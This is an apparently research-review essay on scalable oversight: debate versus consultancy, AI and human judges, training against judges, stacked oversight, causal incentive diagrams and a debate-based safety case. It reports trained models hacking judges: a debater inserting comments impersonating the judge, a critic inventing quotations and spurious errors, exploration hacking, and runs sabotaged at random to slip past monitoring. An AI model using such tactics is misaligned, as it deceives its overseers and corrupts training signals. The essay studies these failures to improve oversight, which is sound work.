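Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage, which suggests that debaters helped partly by finding evidence. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, also tested weak AI judges on mathematics, coding and logic, where debaters had no hidden text to reveal. On these tasks, debate helped little compared with letting the judge answer alone,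 and sometimes lowered accuracy.

Consultancy is also a weak baseline. A judge who believes everything a consultant says is right only half the time, because chance decides which answer the consultant defends. In *open consultancy*, which Fabien Roger proposed in 2024, the AI chooses its own answer. If the AI is right 75% of the time, a judge who always believes it will be too. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Confirmation bias* that they knew of no published test in which an oversight protocol had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a modern frontier model.

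### Does the truth have the advantage?

Elasky and colleagues tested debate as a source of reward labels, using open consultancy as the baseline and hiding nothing from the judge. A stronger model proposed and argued for a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle. In the debate condition, a critic also read the solution and said whether it agreed. A weaker model then labelled the solution correct or incorrect. The researchers used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles. They scored judges with macro-F1, which weights performance on correct and incorrect solutions equally, so a judge that approves everything scores badly.

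| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points | Judge did its own checking, consultancy | Judge did its own checking, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

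The last two columns cover correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed. The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt but remained statistically significant.

In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of checking it. Because the two conditions failed together, the experiment can't show which matters more. Elasky and colleagues consider their explanation a hypothesis, since it rests on only five pairs.

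Where debate helped, judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. This is encouraging for a training signal, but it provides little evidence about whether lies are harder to defend than to refute, because the critic was free to agree, had no reward for winning, and seldom invented flaws. The experiment therefore mostly measured how much a good second opinion helps judges. Nearly all of the benefit came from a single critique, and later rebuttals rarely changed a verdict.

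In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) proposed a protocol in which two experts, instead of competing, look for the point their disagreement depends on, and either can adopt the other's answer. The researchers collected 620 cases in which two models disagreed and one was right, drawn from three sets of expert-level multiple-choice questions. Two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, served as judges.

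| Method | Accuracy with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | Accuracy with GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% |
| Separate advice from both experts | 59.3% | 54.6% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% |
| Better expert alone | 64.4% | 64.9% |

In debate, these weak judges did about as well as they would have by choosing at random between the experts' two answers, so the truth had no visible advantage. A stronger judge did slightly better with debate than with disagreement resolution.

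Disagreement resolution has a different weakness, which is that its accuracy depends almost entirely on whether the experts agree on the right answer. The experts agreed in at least 96% of cases, and the judge accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. With the first pair of experts, reading two separate opinions worked better. Over both pairs, always trusting the better expert would have worked better still, though an overseer may not know which expert that is.

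Jiang and colleagues assume that the experts follow instructions, and consider debate and disagreement resolution similarly vulnerable if they don't. But disagreement resolution seems more vulnerable. A debater's reward gives it a reason to expose the opponent's lie, whereas two experts who gain from the same wrong answer can agree on it, and the judge will probably accept it.

### What happens when training targets the judge

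None of these experiments trained the debaters, so they can't show what happens when a system searches for whatever persuades its judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics problems using verdicts from a weaker Gemini model. The judge was frozen, so a chance node describes it exactly. The trained model played both debaters: Alice, who wrote a solution, and Bob, who criticised it. Alice's reward was the share of eight sampled verdicts that favoured her, and Bob received the rest.

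Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell. She learned to add comments impersonating the judge, and about 90% of her solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete. With Bob, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer, and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without Bob and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. The lasting accuracy matters more than the two-point gain, because a developer without known answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

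Bob also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, his critiques grew much longer and he won almost every debate, including those where Alice was right. The researchers fixed this by penalising critiques over a limit of 50 to 150 words, but a short critique may not have room to explain a subtle error. They think players trained through debate will probably learn to exploit the judge unless designers restrict them.

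In another experiment, the judge could not reason before its verdict and had to respond in 50 words or fewer. Bob, the critic, then learned to bluff, inventing quotations and falsely claiming that Alice had misread the problem. Giving Alice a rebuttal to answer him made the judge's verdicts more reliable, although a rebuttal had added little in Elasky and colleagues' experiment.

The least encouraging result came from training Bob with the correct answers. He learned to classify Alice's solutions accurately, but when the researchers rewarded him for convincing the judge of the truth, he improved only slowly. An AI can therefore identify a wrong solution without being able to convince the judge that it is wrong. In a similar experiment on easier mathematics, Wells and colleagues (2026) found that solutions became more accurate while the critic increasingly won with spurious objections.

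*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) studied simpler training without a critic. Small Qwen models were trained on school mathematics problems, and frozen AI judges rewarded solutions they rated correct. With a weak judge, the share of the smallest model's answers that won approval rose from 68% to 100%, while its accuracy on new problems fell from 33% to 9%. With a stronger judge, approval rose only from 47% to 58% and accuracy stayed at 33%. Even the stronger judge accepted some simple mistakes, including a solution that correctly found that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

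The better a judge could tell correct from incorrect before training, the less deeply the trained model fooled it. The gap in ability between the judge and the model was a weaker predictor. But Wang tested only 12 combinations, too few to separate the two explanations. Almost all the judges were also at least as large as the models they judged.

### Do people update well?

People bring expectations to a judgement, including about the AI they are judging. Recchia and colleagues studied this in two experiments in which they told participants that the AI was right most of the time.

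In the first, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. They could question an AI model that had answered exactly three of the four correctly. Their accuracy rose from 55% before the conversation to 71% afterwards, still below the 75% they would have scored by accepting the model's original answers. Half the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers, much like a one-round debate. This didn't significantly improve their overall accuracy, but it did help when the model was wrong, according to an analysis that was not planned in advance.

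In the second experiment, people had more time and could check the answers. For each of 48 questions, 106 freelancers read GPT-4's answer and then researched online for about 20 minutes. Afterward they were more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. A bonus of $15 for every correct answer didn't prevent this. Recchia and colleagues suggest that finding support for any one of the AI's claims made people trust its conclusion.

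In a diagram, the search results are a new parent of the verdict, which ought to help. But the AI's answer also affects what the person searches for and how they interpret the results, so the new evidence is not independent of the claim being judged.

Another ten people researched the questions without seeing any AI answer. Their average accuracy was 73%, about the same as everyone else's, and two of them did better than all 106 people in the main experiment. Ten people are too few to show that the AI's answer made the others less accurate, but it clearly didn't help them much.

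In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found that people can change their minds for the better. They recruited 507 people for five experiments about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. About half the participants in each experiment started with a false belief about the general topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposing answers to a more specific question.

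Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. In consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be chance. The debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve, but it also finished higher. This is a better result than the example of the referee who ignores his honest linesmen might suggest. A false belief about an obscure technology is probably easier to correct than a settled distrust of the people providing the evidence.

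Irving and colleagues suggested taking a majority vote of several judges. Carro and colleagues found some support for this. When they combined participants' verdicts by vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% afterwards. Letting participants discuss the debate with one another brought no further improvement.

Neither research team trained an AI to exploit its human judges. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues give a reason to worry that an AI could do so. They found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This is most relevant to consultancy, where the judge hears from only one persuasive system. Debate needs AI to be more persuasive when it is right, and these results don't show whether it is.

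In the patch debate, suppose greater persuasive skill raises the chance that a true objection succeeds from 0.7 to 0.9, and the chance that a false one succeeds from 0.4 to 0.8. Alice then wins 20% of debates when she is honest, down from 60%, and 10% when she lies, down from 30%. Training still favours honesty, but by 10 percentage points instead of 30. If greater skill raised the false objection's chance above 0.9, training would favour lying. Hackenburg and colleagues' result is compatible with either outcome.

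### Critics and subquestions with real people

Most of the evidence about AI critics working with people is older. Saunders and colleagues (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022) and McAleese and colleagues (*LLM critics help catch LLM bugs*, 2024) found that AI critiques helped people spot flaws in summaries and code, but the critics also reported problems that didn't exist. More recent work has mostly used AI judges. In 2026 Gould and colleagues found that adding a critique improved the judge's accuracy, but that selecting critiques for their success against the other side added little. These experiments don't show whether a critic trained for a long time against human judges would behave like the bluffing Bob or whether people would see through it.

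There is even less evidence from real people about amplification. The nearest recent test is part of Recchia and colleagues' second experiment, in which half the freelancers received a list of AI-written questions to research, such as what a certain Lojban word means. People with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%. Experts judged only about 40% of the suggested questions likely to help, so the result is better evidence about poor subquestions than about splitting a problem well. Participants also had to find the answers themselves, whereas in amplification an AI would supply them.

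Recchia and colleagues then automated the whole process. One model split an answer into factual claims, a search tool checked each claim, and a model combined the results. This did no better than asking a model the original question directly. However, this was a single attempt that tested only one way of splitting. The 2018 amplification experiments used a hand-written algorithm for that step.

There is no direct test of amplification in which people split the tasks and combine the results over several rounds of training. Wu and colleagues' book-summarising experiment came closer to this than anything Recchia and colleagues tried.

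### Can an AI judge stand in for a person?

Carro and colleagues collected more than 75,000 AI verdicts on the same debates that people read. The AI results in the table come from judges that were not told what to believe.

| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

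The changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. The decline for Claude Sonnet 4 was not.

The AI judges had probably seen the relevant facts in training, so a debate was more likely to mislead them than to help them, whereas most people had to learn the facts from the debaters. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers instructed some AI judges to hold a false belief about the topic. With this instruction, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 13% before the debate to 8% after it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 4% to 20%. But as Carro and colleagues acknowledge, a model told to hold a belief may defend it because it is following the instruction rather than because it is mistaken.

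Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, found a different pattern with factual claims. Debate beat consultancy for human judges and for every kind of AI judge they tried. AI judges that role-played particular people reached 78.5% accuracy, higher than the human judges and the other AI judges.

An experiment with AI judges could make debate look either better or worse than it would be with people. No simple correction would fix this, because the difference depends on the model, what it already knows and how researchers give it beliefs. Under Irving and colleagues' plan, a model trained to predict human verdicts would judge most debates, so developers would have to check that model against people on debates. Matching people's answers to ordinary questions wouldn't show that it changes its verdict when they do.

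This problem does not arise if the actual judge is an AI. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a previous generation of models may well supervise the next, in which case their experiments are a small-scale version of the real arrangement. The remaining question is whether the AI is a good enough judge.

Increasing Carro and colleagues' panels from three to seven AI judges didn't significantly improve accuracy. In three-judge panels made up of copies of one model, outnumbered judges switched to the majority's answer during discussion 26% of the time when they were right and 18% of the time when they were wrong. In seven-judge panels that mixed different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%, but the benefit could have come from either the different models or the different personas assigned to them.

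AI judges may also favour work like their own. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, reports that six recent models, given tasks from Epoch's own work, preferred their own output to better human work. A judge with this bias could teach a learning agent to imitate the judge's habits, and could mark down a better human demonstration. Epoch's tasks involved no training and no opposing critic, so they didn't test how strong that effect would be or whether a critic would correct it. The result is consistent with the earlier finding, in *The Future of Facts*, that models can prefer a stronger model's output to their own, because a model might recognise better work from another AI and still undervalue work by people.

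### Can oversight be stacked?

Recursive reward modelling and amplification both use a trusted system to oversee the next, stronger one. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often a chain of such steps would succeed. In its experiments, language models of different strengths played four games between an overseer and an opponent trying to defeat it. Depending on the game, the overseer judged a debate, looked for a hidden backdoor in code, tried to identify the liar in the party game Mafia, or tried to stop a fictional AI from escaping its company.

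The researchers rated the players on the Elo scale from chess, where two equal players each have a 50% chance of winning and a player 400 points ahead has a 91% chance. They gave each model separate ratings as an overseer and as an opponent in each game. They compared these with the model's general rating, taken from a public website where people vote on chatbots' answers.

With a gap of 400 points in general ability and the best number of intermediate steps, the estimated success rates were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for backdoors and 9.4% for the escape game. Debate's lead is misleading because a judge who guesses at random picks the right side half the time, while a player who acts at random in the other games almost never wins.

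Adding steps narrows the ability gap at each one, but every step has to succeed. Suppose an overseer has a 400-point advantage in the game over an opponent of equal general ability, and each point of general ability adds one point in the game. Against an opponent 400 points stronger in general ability, the overseer succeeds 50% of the time. If it first oversees a model 200 points stronger, which then oversees the final one, each step succeeds 76% of the time and both succeed 58% of the time. With four equal steps, the chance that all succeed falls to 52%. If the overseer has no initial advantage, a single step succeeds 9% of the time, and two steps both succeed only 6% of the time. Adding steps can therefore extend oversight that already works, but it can't make oversight reliable when the game favours the opponent.

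The calculation treats the steps as independent, so it leaves out errors that an assistant passes on to its successor. It also assumes that a model becomes trustworthy once its overseer wins the game. But catching one attempt at deception doesn't make a model honest, and the next overseer could be a model that has learned to hide its attempts better. The opponents in these games were prompted to deceive, and that kind of deception may be easier to detect than deception learned in training.

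The most hopeful result was that stronger judges did better in debates, while stronger debaters were no better at misleading them. Recchia and colleagues point out that the better judges may simply have known more of the answers already, because the questions didn't get harder as the models got stronger. Wang also found that the judge's own skill predicted the depth of exploitation better than the gap in ability did, so the gap may not be the right thing to measure.

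Engels and colleagues measured single steps and calculated the rest. Kenton and colleagues carried out one real step, using a weaker judge to train a stronger agent, but didn't then use that agent to judge an even stronger one.

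## How far can the diagrams be trusted?

Experiments with judges can supply numbers that a diagram leaves open, but they can't show whether the diagram is right, which depends first on the choice of nodes.

### What goes into a node

One objection to the diagrams is that the contents of the nodes matter more than the connections between them. In a diagram of debate, for example, the verdict is a single node that represents all of a human judge's reasoning between reading the debate and picking a winner.

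Modellers can also divide up similar processes differently, which makes protocols hard to compare. The diagram of amplification has separate nodes for the subquestions, the subanswers and the user's estimate, while the diagram of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning has no node for how the robot works out what the human wants. Amplification has more nodes because it specifies a training target in detail, whereas cooperative inverse reinforcement learning leaves the method of inferring preferences from actions mostly unspecified. The number of nodes therefore doesn't show which protocol is safer or has more parts that can fail.

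Everitt and colleagues accept that modellers have this freedom, and describe a trade-off between representing details and showing the big picture. Their diagram of standard reinforcement learning uses a single node for the whole state of the environment, which includes the reward function if it is a program the agent can modify. Giving the reward function a separate node shows the path action → reward function → reward, which is otherwise hidden within action → state → reward. Modellers can also leave out some variables by averaging over their values. Everitt and colleagues do this with the reward model but can't do it with the user's preferences.

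The same choice arises for a single human evaluation:

```
[patch] ---> (evaluation) ---> {reward}

[patch] ---> (observation) ---> (belief) ---> (verdict) ---> {reward}
```

Both diagrams can be accurate, and both permit an instrumental control incentive on every variable between the patch and the reward. But suppose three reviewers each reject 30% of flawed patches, for different reasons. The last column gives the results when an assistant points to the faulty line.

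| Reviewer | Sees the faulty line | Recognises the fault | Rejects a patch they know is flawed | Rejection rate | Rejection rate with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skims the code | 30% | 100% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| Is new to the language | 100% | 30% | 100% | 30% | 30% |
| Has a deadline to meet | 100% | 100% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

A diagram with a single evaluation node represents the three reviewers identically, so it doesn't show that the assistant will help only the one who skims. The longer diagram shows where each reviewer fails. But because it has no arrow from the patch to the verdict that bypasses belief, it also rules out the possibility that a patch's friendly tone makes a reviewer reluctant to reject it even when they know it is flawed. How many nodes the evaluation needs depends on which changes the designers are considering.

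### One decision or many

The path criterion can rule out an incentive but can't establish one, and it covers only a single decision by a single agent. Everitt and colleagues note in *Agent Incentives* that this is enough for supervised learning and for choosing one policy in reinforcement learning. An analyst can also reduce several decisions to one by fixing the policies behind the later ones. In a debate where Alice answers, Bob replies and Alice rebuts, the analyst would treat Bob's reply and Alice's rebuttal as chance nodes and analyse only her opening answer.

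The conclusions then apply only to this Bob. Suppose Alice wins 60% of debates when she is honest, 10% when she lies about costs, and 80% when she lies about risks, because Bob is bad at refuting lies about risks. Her best policy against this Bob is to lie about risks. If Bob learns to refute those lies as well as he refutes lies about costs, she will win only 10% of debates with either lie, and her best policy will be honesty.

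In preliminary debate training runs, Kenton and colleagues found that debate with a frozen model as the critic did no better than training without a critic. They concluded that Bob, the critic, has to learn alongside Alice.

Analysing a multi-agent diagram means finding equilibria without fixing any decisions in advance. A game may have several equilibria, so *Reasoning about Causality in Games* considers questions about all of them at once, such as whether setting a variable to some value would raise an agent's expected payoff in *every* equilibrium. It also shows how to find *subgames*, parts of a game that can be analysed on their own. An equilibrium is *subgame perfect* if every agent's policy is also optimal in each subgame, including those that never arise in play.

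Subgame perfection rules out the equilibrium of the patch game in which the reviewer rejects everything and the AI sends polished patches anyway. If a plain patch arrived and made a favourable impression, approving it would be worth 0.86 − 2 × 0.14 = 0.58 to the reviewer on average, so rejecting it would be a mistake. Training could still get stuck in this equilibrium, because an AI that earns nothing from either kind of patch has no reason to switch, and a reviewer who never sees plain patches can't learn that they are worth approving.

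### Strength and change

*Agent Incentives* also acknowledges that graphical results don't show how strong incentives are relative to each other. Adding probabilities to the graph solves this, as it did in the patch example, but designers often have to choose a training scheme before they can measure those probabilities.

Relationships that change during training are harder to represent. Suppose a coding agent can't write to the file of stored verdicts until someone changes a setting halfway through training. A diagram without an arrow from the agent's action to the stored verdict becomes wrong when the setting changes. The modeller could include the arrow from the start and add a node for the setting that turns its effect on. But the path would then exist throughout training, so the graph couldn't rule out tampering even before the change. Separate diagrams for the two periods would avoid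 this, provided the modeller knows when the setting will change.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) uses two diagrams to represent an agent that keeps learning. The *learning world* diagram shows how the agent learns from what it observes, and the *planning world* diagram defines the world in which it calculates its best action. A single policy governs every decision node, so the notation covers many actions. The planning world can deliberately differ from the real one. Holtman uses this to design an agent whose reward function people can keep improving through a terminal, and the design suppresses the agent's incentive to manipulate those improvements. These diagrams specify how to build an agent, but developers who train a language model by reinforcement learning don't specify a planning world, so they have no such diagram to inspect.

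### Does a trained system pursue its utility node?

Developers often freeze an AI after training, and it then receives no more reward. Everitt and colleagues therefore call the agent's utility "a kind of fiction". They defend its use by adopting the *intentional stance*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for explaining a system's behaviour as if the system had beliefs and goals. On this view, the utility node doesn't have to correspond to anything inside the AI, as long as treating the AI as a reward maximiser predicts its behaviour. They acknowledge that this perspective is less useful for problems such as limited reasoning ability and inputs designed to make an imperfect system fail.

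A more serious objection is that different goals can earn the same reward in training. Suppose every patch that won approval in training also turned a status light green. An AI that learned to turn the light green would have received as much reward as one that learned to win approval. If a broken script later turns the light green for every patch, the AI that learned to pursue the light has no reason to fix bugs. The diagram, whose utility node is approval, would predict that it keeps trying to fix them.

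This is an example of *goal misgeneralisation*. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from *reward misspecification*, where the reward doesn't match what the developers intended. Diagrams can expose some misspecified rewards, for instance by showing that the truth has no path to the reward, but they can't expose goal misgeneralisation, because the graph is the same whichever goal the AI learns. The theorem on the impossibility of eliciting latent knowledge relies on a similar ambiguity between honest agents and evaluation simulators.

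Kenton and colleagues provide some evidence for the intentional stance. They instructed Alice to give wrong final answers, and at first she did, although she sometimes revealed the instruction with remarks like "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". As training rewarded her for convincing the judge, she stopped following the instruction, and her peak accuracy was close to that of an Alice without it. Bob likewise disregarded an instruction to confirm correct solutions, and became just as adversarial as a Bob told to attack. But when the researchers weakened the judge and told Bob to mislead it, he kept inventing errors, because the judge kept believing him.

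In all these cases, behaviour followed the reward, as the diagram would predict. But Kenton and colleagues consider a misleading prompt a relatively mild test, and a goal acquired in training might be harder to change. They also tested the models on the same kind of mathematics problems used in training, where different goals might produce the same behaviour even if they would produce different behaviour elsewhere.

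### Does training reach the equilibrium?

An equilibrium can favour honesty even if training never reaches it. Guan and Hou trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on prover-estimator debate, using questions about long passages. The prover broke an answer into subclaims, the estimator gave each a probability, and stronger models judged the subclaim at the end of the debate. The estimator learned from its *Brier score*, the squared difference between its probability and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false). Lower scores are better, and an estimator that always gives 50% scores 0.25. The prover received reward for exposing the estimator's errors and for reaching correct answers.

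Neither the estimator nor the prover learned much. With the smallest models, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. Larger models did no better. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter version, the subclaims were barely related to one another, and the estimator's probabilities were all close to 50%. Guan and Hou call this an "incentive–optimization mismatch", meaning that training did not produce the behavior that the game's incentives favor.

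The smallest prover's policy hardly moved from where it started, so it barely responded to its incentives, and the results don't show that the protocol rewards bad arguments. Small models, short debates and unreliable judging may all have contributed, though Guan and Hou believe scale alone doesn't explain the problem. Their game also differed from the one in the theorem because they trained the estimator for accuracy, whereas Bob in the original protocol receives the opposite of Alice's reward.

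Kenton and colleagues had more success with a simpler form of debate and much more capable models. To check whether training had converged, they matched each version of Alice and Bob against opponents from slightly earlier and later in training. Bob seemed to stop improving after about 25% of training and Alice after about 40%, and there was no clear sign that the two were cycling through the same strategies. This is consistent with an equilibrium, but opponents this similar might all miss the same winning strategy.

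An AI could also deliberately prevent training from reaching an equilibrium. Buhl and colleagues use the term *exploration hacking* for when a model avoids a highly rewarded strategy so that training won't reinforce it. For example, a debater might never use a good counterargument that it doesn't want people to know about. One proposed check is to freeze Alice and train Bob further. If Alice's reward doesn't fall much, that is some evidence that she wasn't holding back.

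### Which nodes are decisions?

The modeller also has to decide which parts of a system are agents. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects.

Their example is a mouse that can choose to go left or right on an icy floor. It ends up where it intended 75% of the time and slips the other way the rest of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so the mouse finds it with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 if it chooses right, and 0.30 if it chooses left. If the experimenter starts putting the cheese on the left 90% of the time, a mouse that learns of the change will start choosing left. The mouse's choice is a decision because the mouse adapts to such changes, and would stop adapting if its choice no longer affected anything.

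A similar test identifies the utility. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it found the cheese, the mouse would stop adapting to changes in the ice, so position matters only as a means of finding the cheese. Finding the cheese is the utility, because the mouse would adapt to changes in how it finds cheese even if finding it had no further effects.

A thermostat on its own fails the test, because it would keep switching the heater on in a cold room even if someone had rewired the heater to cool. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. Similarly, reinforcement learning is an agent, but the frozen policy it produces generally isn't.

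Humans usually pass this test because they change their verdicts when the consequences change. If reviewers heard that approved patches would now go straight to customers instead of to another reviewer, most would become stricter, so their verdict belongs in a decision node. A frozen reward model would give the same scores as before, so its scores belong in a chance node. Diagrams usually draw the person as a chance node too, which is reasonable for raters who never learn what happens to the work they score, but not for a reviewer who sees the consequences and adjusts.

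The proof that the test recovers the right diagram assumes that agents always act optimally and that the experimenter can change how every variable works. Nobody can do this to a human overseer, but the researchers also recommend the test as a thought experiment.

Mislabelling an agent can hide an incentive. In a common form of reinforcement learning, an *actor* chooses actions on the advice of a *critic*, which tries to predict each action's reward. Christiano pointed out in 2019 that one could reasonably draw only the critic as an agent. In that diagram, no path from the critic's advice to its utility passes through the state of the world, so the path criterion wrongly implies that the system has no incentive to influence the world. Drawing both as agents corrects the diagram, but the criterion no longer applies. *Discovering Agents* concludes that researchers would need a new incentive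 concept to capture their combined influence. Drawing the actor and critic as a single agent also works, and makes the incentive visible.

Even with the right decisions marked, the path criterion can mislead. Irving and colleagues expect a model that predicts human verdicts to judge most debates:

```
[statement] ---> (predicted verdict) ---> {reward}
     |
     +---------> (human's opinion)
```

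No path runs from the human's opinion to the reward, so the criterion rules out an incentive to control that opinion. But if people fall for flattery, a model trained on their verdicts will reward flattery, and the debater will learn a skill that also works on people. The rule for the human's opinion affects the rule for the predicted verdict, so an arrow runs between their mechanism nodes. *Discovering Agents* identifies the same problem in the recommender example from *Agent Incentives*, and concludes that graphical incentive analysis is reliable only if no arrows run into the mechanisms of chance and utility nodes. The missing path appears when the diagram includes the predictor's training, with human feedback as a parent of the reward.

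### What other models make explicit

An incentive diagram doesn't represent computing time, so it looks the same whether Bob needs a second or a century to find the flaw in Alice's argument. Complexity theory makes computing time explicit. Buhl and colleagues note that debaters with unlimited computing power can help a polynomial-time judge decide any problem in NEXP if the rules include *cross-examination*. This class includes PSPACE, and even checking a proposed solution to one of its problems can take exponentially long. For realistic debaters, they instead require that Bob need at most polynomially more computation than Alice. But these theorems treat the judge as a procedure that runs correctly. They leave out statements that influence the judge in some other way, like the comments impersonating the judge in Kenton and colleagues' experiment. The modeller has to decide whether to include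 this kind of influence in a diagram.

*The Oversight Game* explicitly models the burden of human attention. At each step, the AI either acts alone or asks for oversight, while the person either trusts it or oversees. The person can change or stop an action only if the AI asks and the person oversees. Some versions of this game are *Markov potential games*, where if either player alone changes policy, a single shared quantity changes by exactly as much as that player gains or loses. The players can then reach an approximate equilibrium by learning independently. Under a further assumption about the burden of asking, any extra autonomy that benefits the AI cannot harm the person.

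A multi-agent diagram could include these choices, but the graph wouldn't show whether the rewards have the required property, because that depends on the rewards' numerical values. The game includes little detail about how the person judges danger. In its grid-world experiment, the simulated person picks a random move that avoids immediate danger. A diagram could add an arrow from the AI's behaviour to what the person believes is dangerous.

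A *safety case* sets out the reasoning and evidence for believing that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for an AI that does research for an AI company in an offline data centre, which the developers reset after each task. Their argument makes four main claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium that no better policy could disrupt.
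2. Near that equilibrium, the AI rarely makes mistakes.
3. Continued training keeps mistakes rare during deployment.
4. The few remaining mistakes can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

Diagrams mainly help support the claim that mistakes are rare at equilibrium, but they can't show how rare. Buhl and colleagues assume that a model of human judgement will decide the debates. Human judgements about the world may be systematically wrong, and the model may also make systematic errors in predicting them. A diagram can show where these errors enter, but the safety case also needs limits on how large they can be.

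The claim about remaining mistakes also needs more detail. Suppose sabotaging a project takes 10 bad actions in a run of 200, and the AI makes mistakes 1% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, 10 or more will occur in about one run in 25,000. But an AI that behaves perfectly in four runs out of five and takes 10 bad actions in the other also has an average error rate of 1%. The safety case therefore needs to limit errors within each run, or catch them before the run ends. Buhl and colleagues require the runs to be isolated so that they can't coordinate, but an AI that chose at random which runs to sabotage wouldn't need to coordinate them. Buhl and colleagues don't consider the overall argument strong with current techniques.

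Diagrams can still help check such an argument for gaps. In the same scenario, another copy of the AI advises the company's researchers, and Buhl and colleagues require a separate argument that using both copies adds no risk. Mechanism nodes show why that separate argument is necessary. Both copies' policies come from the same trained model, so the adviser could recommend trusting a sabotaged result even if it never exchanged a message with the copy that produced it.
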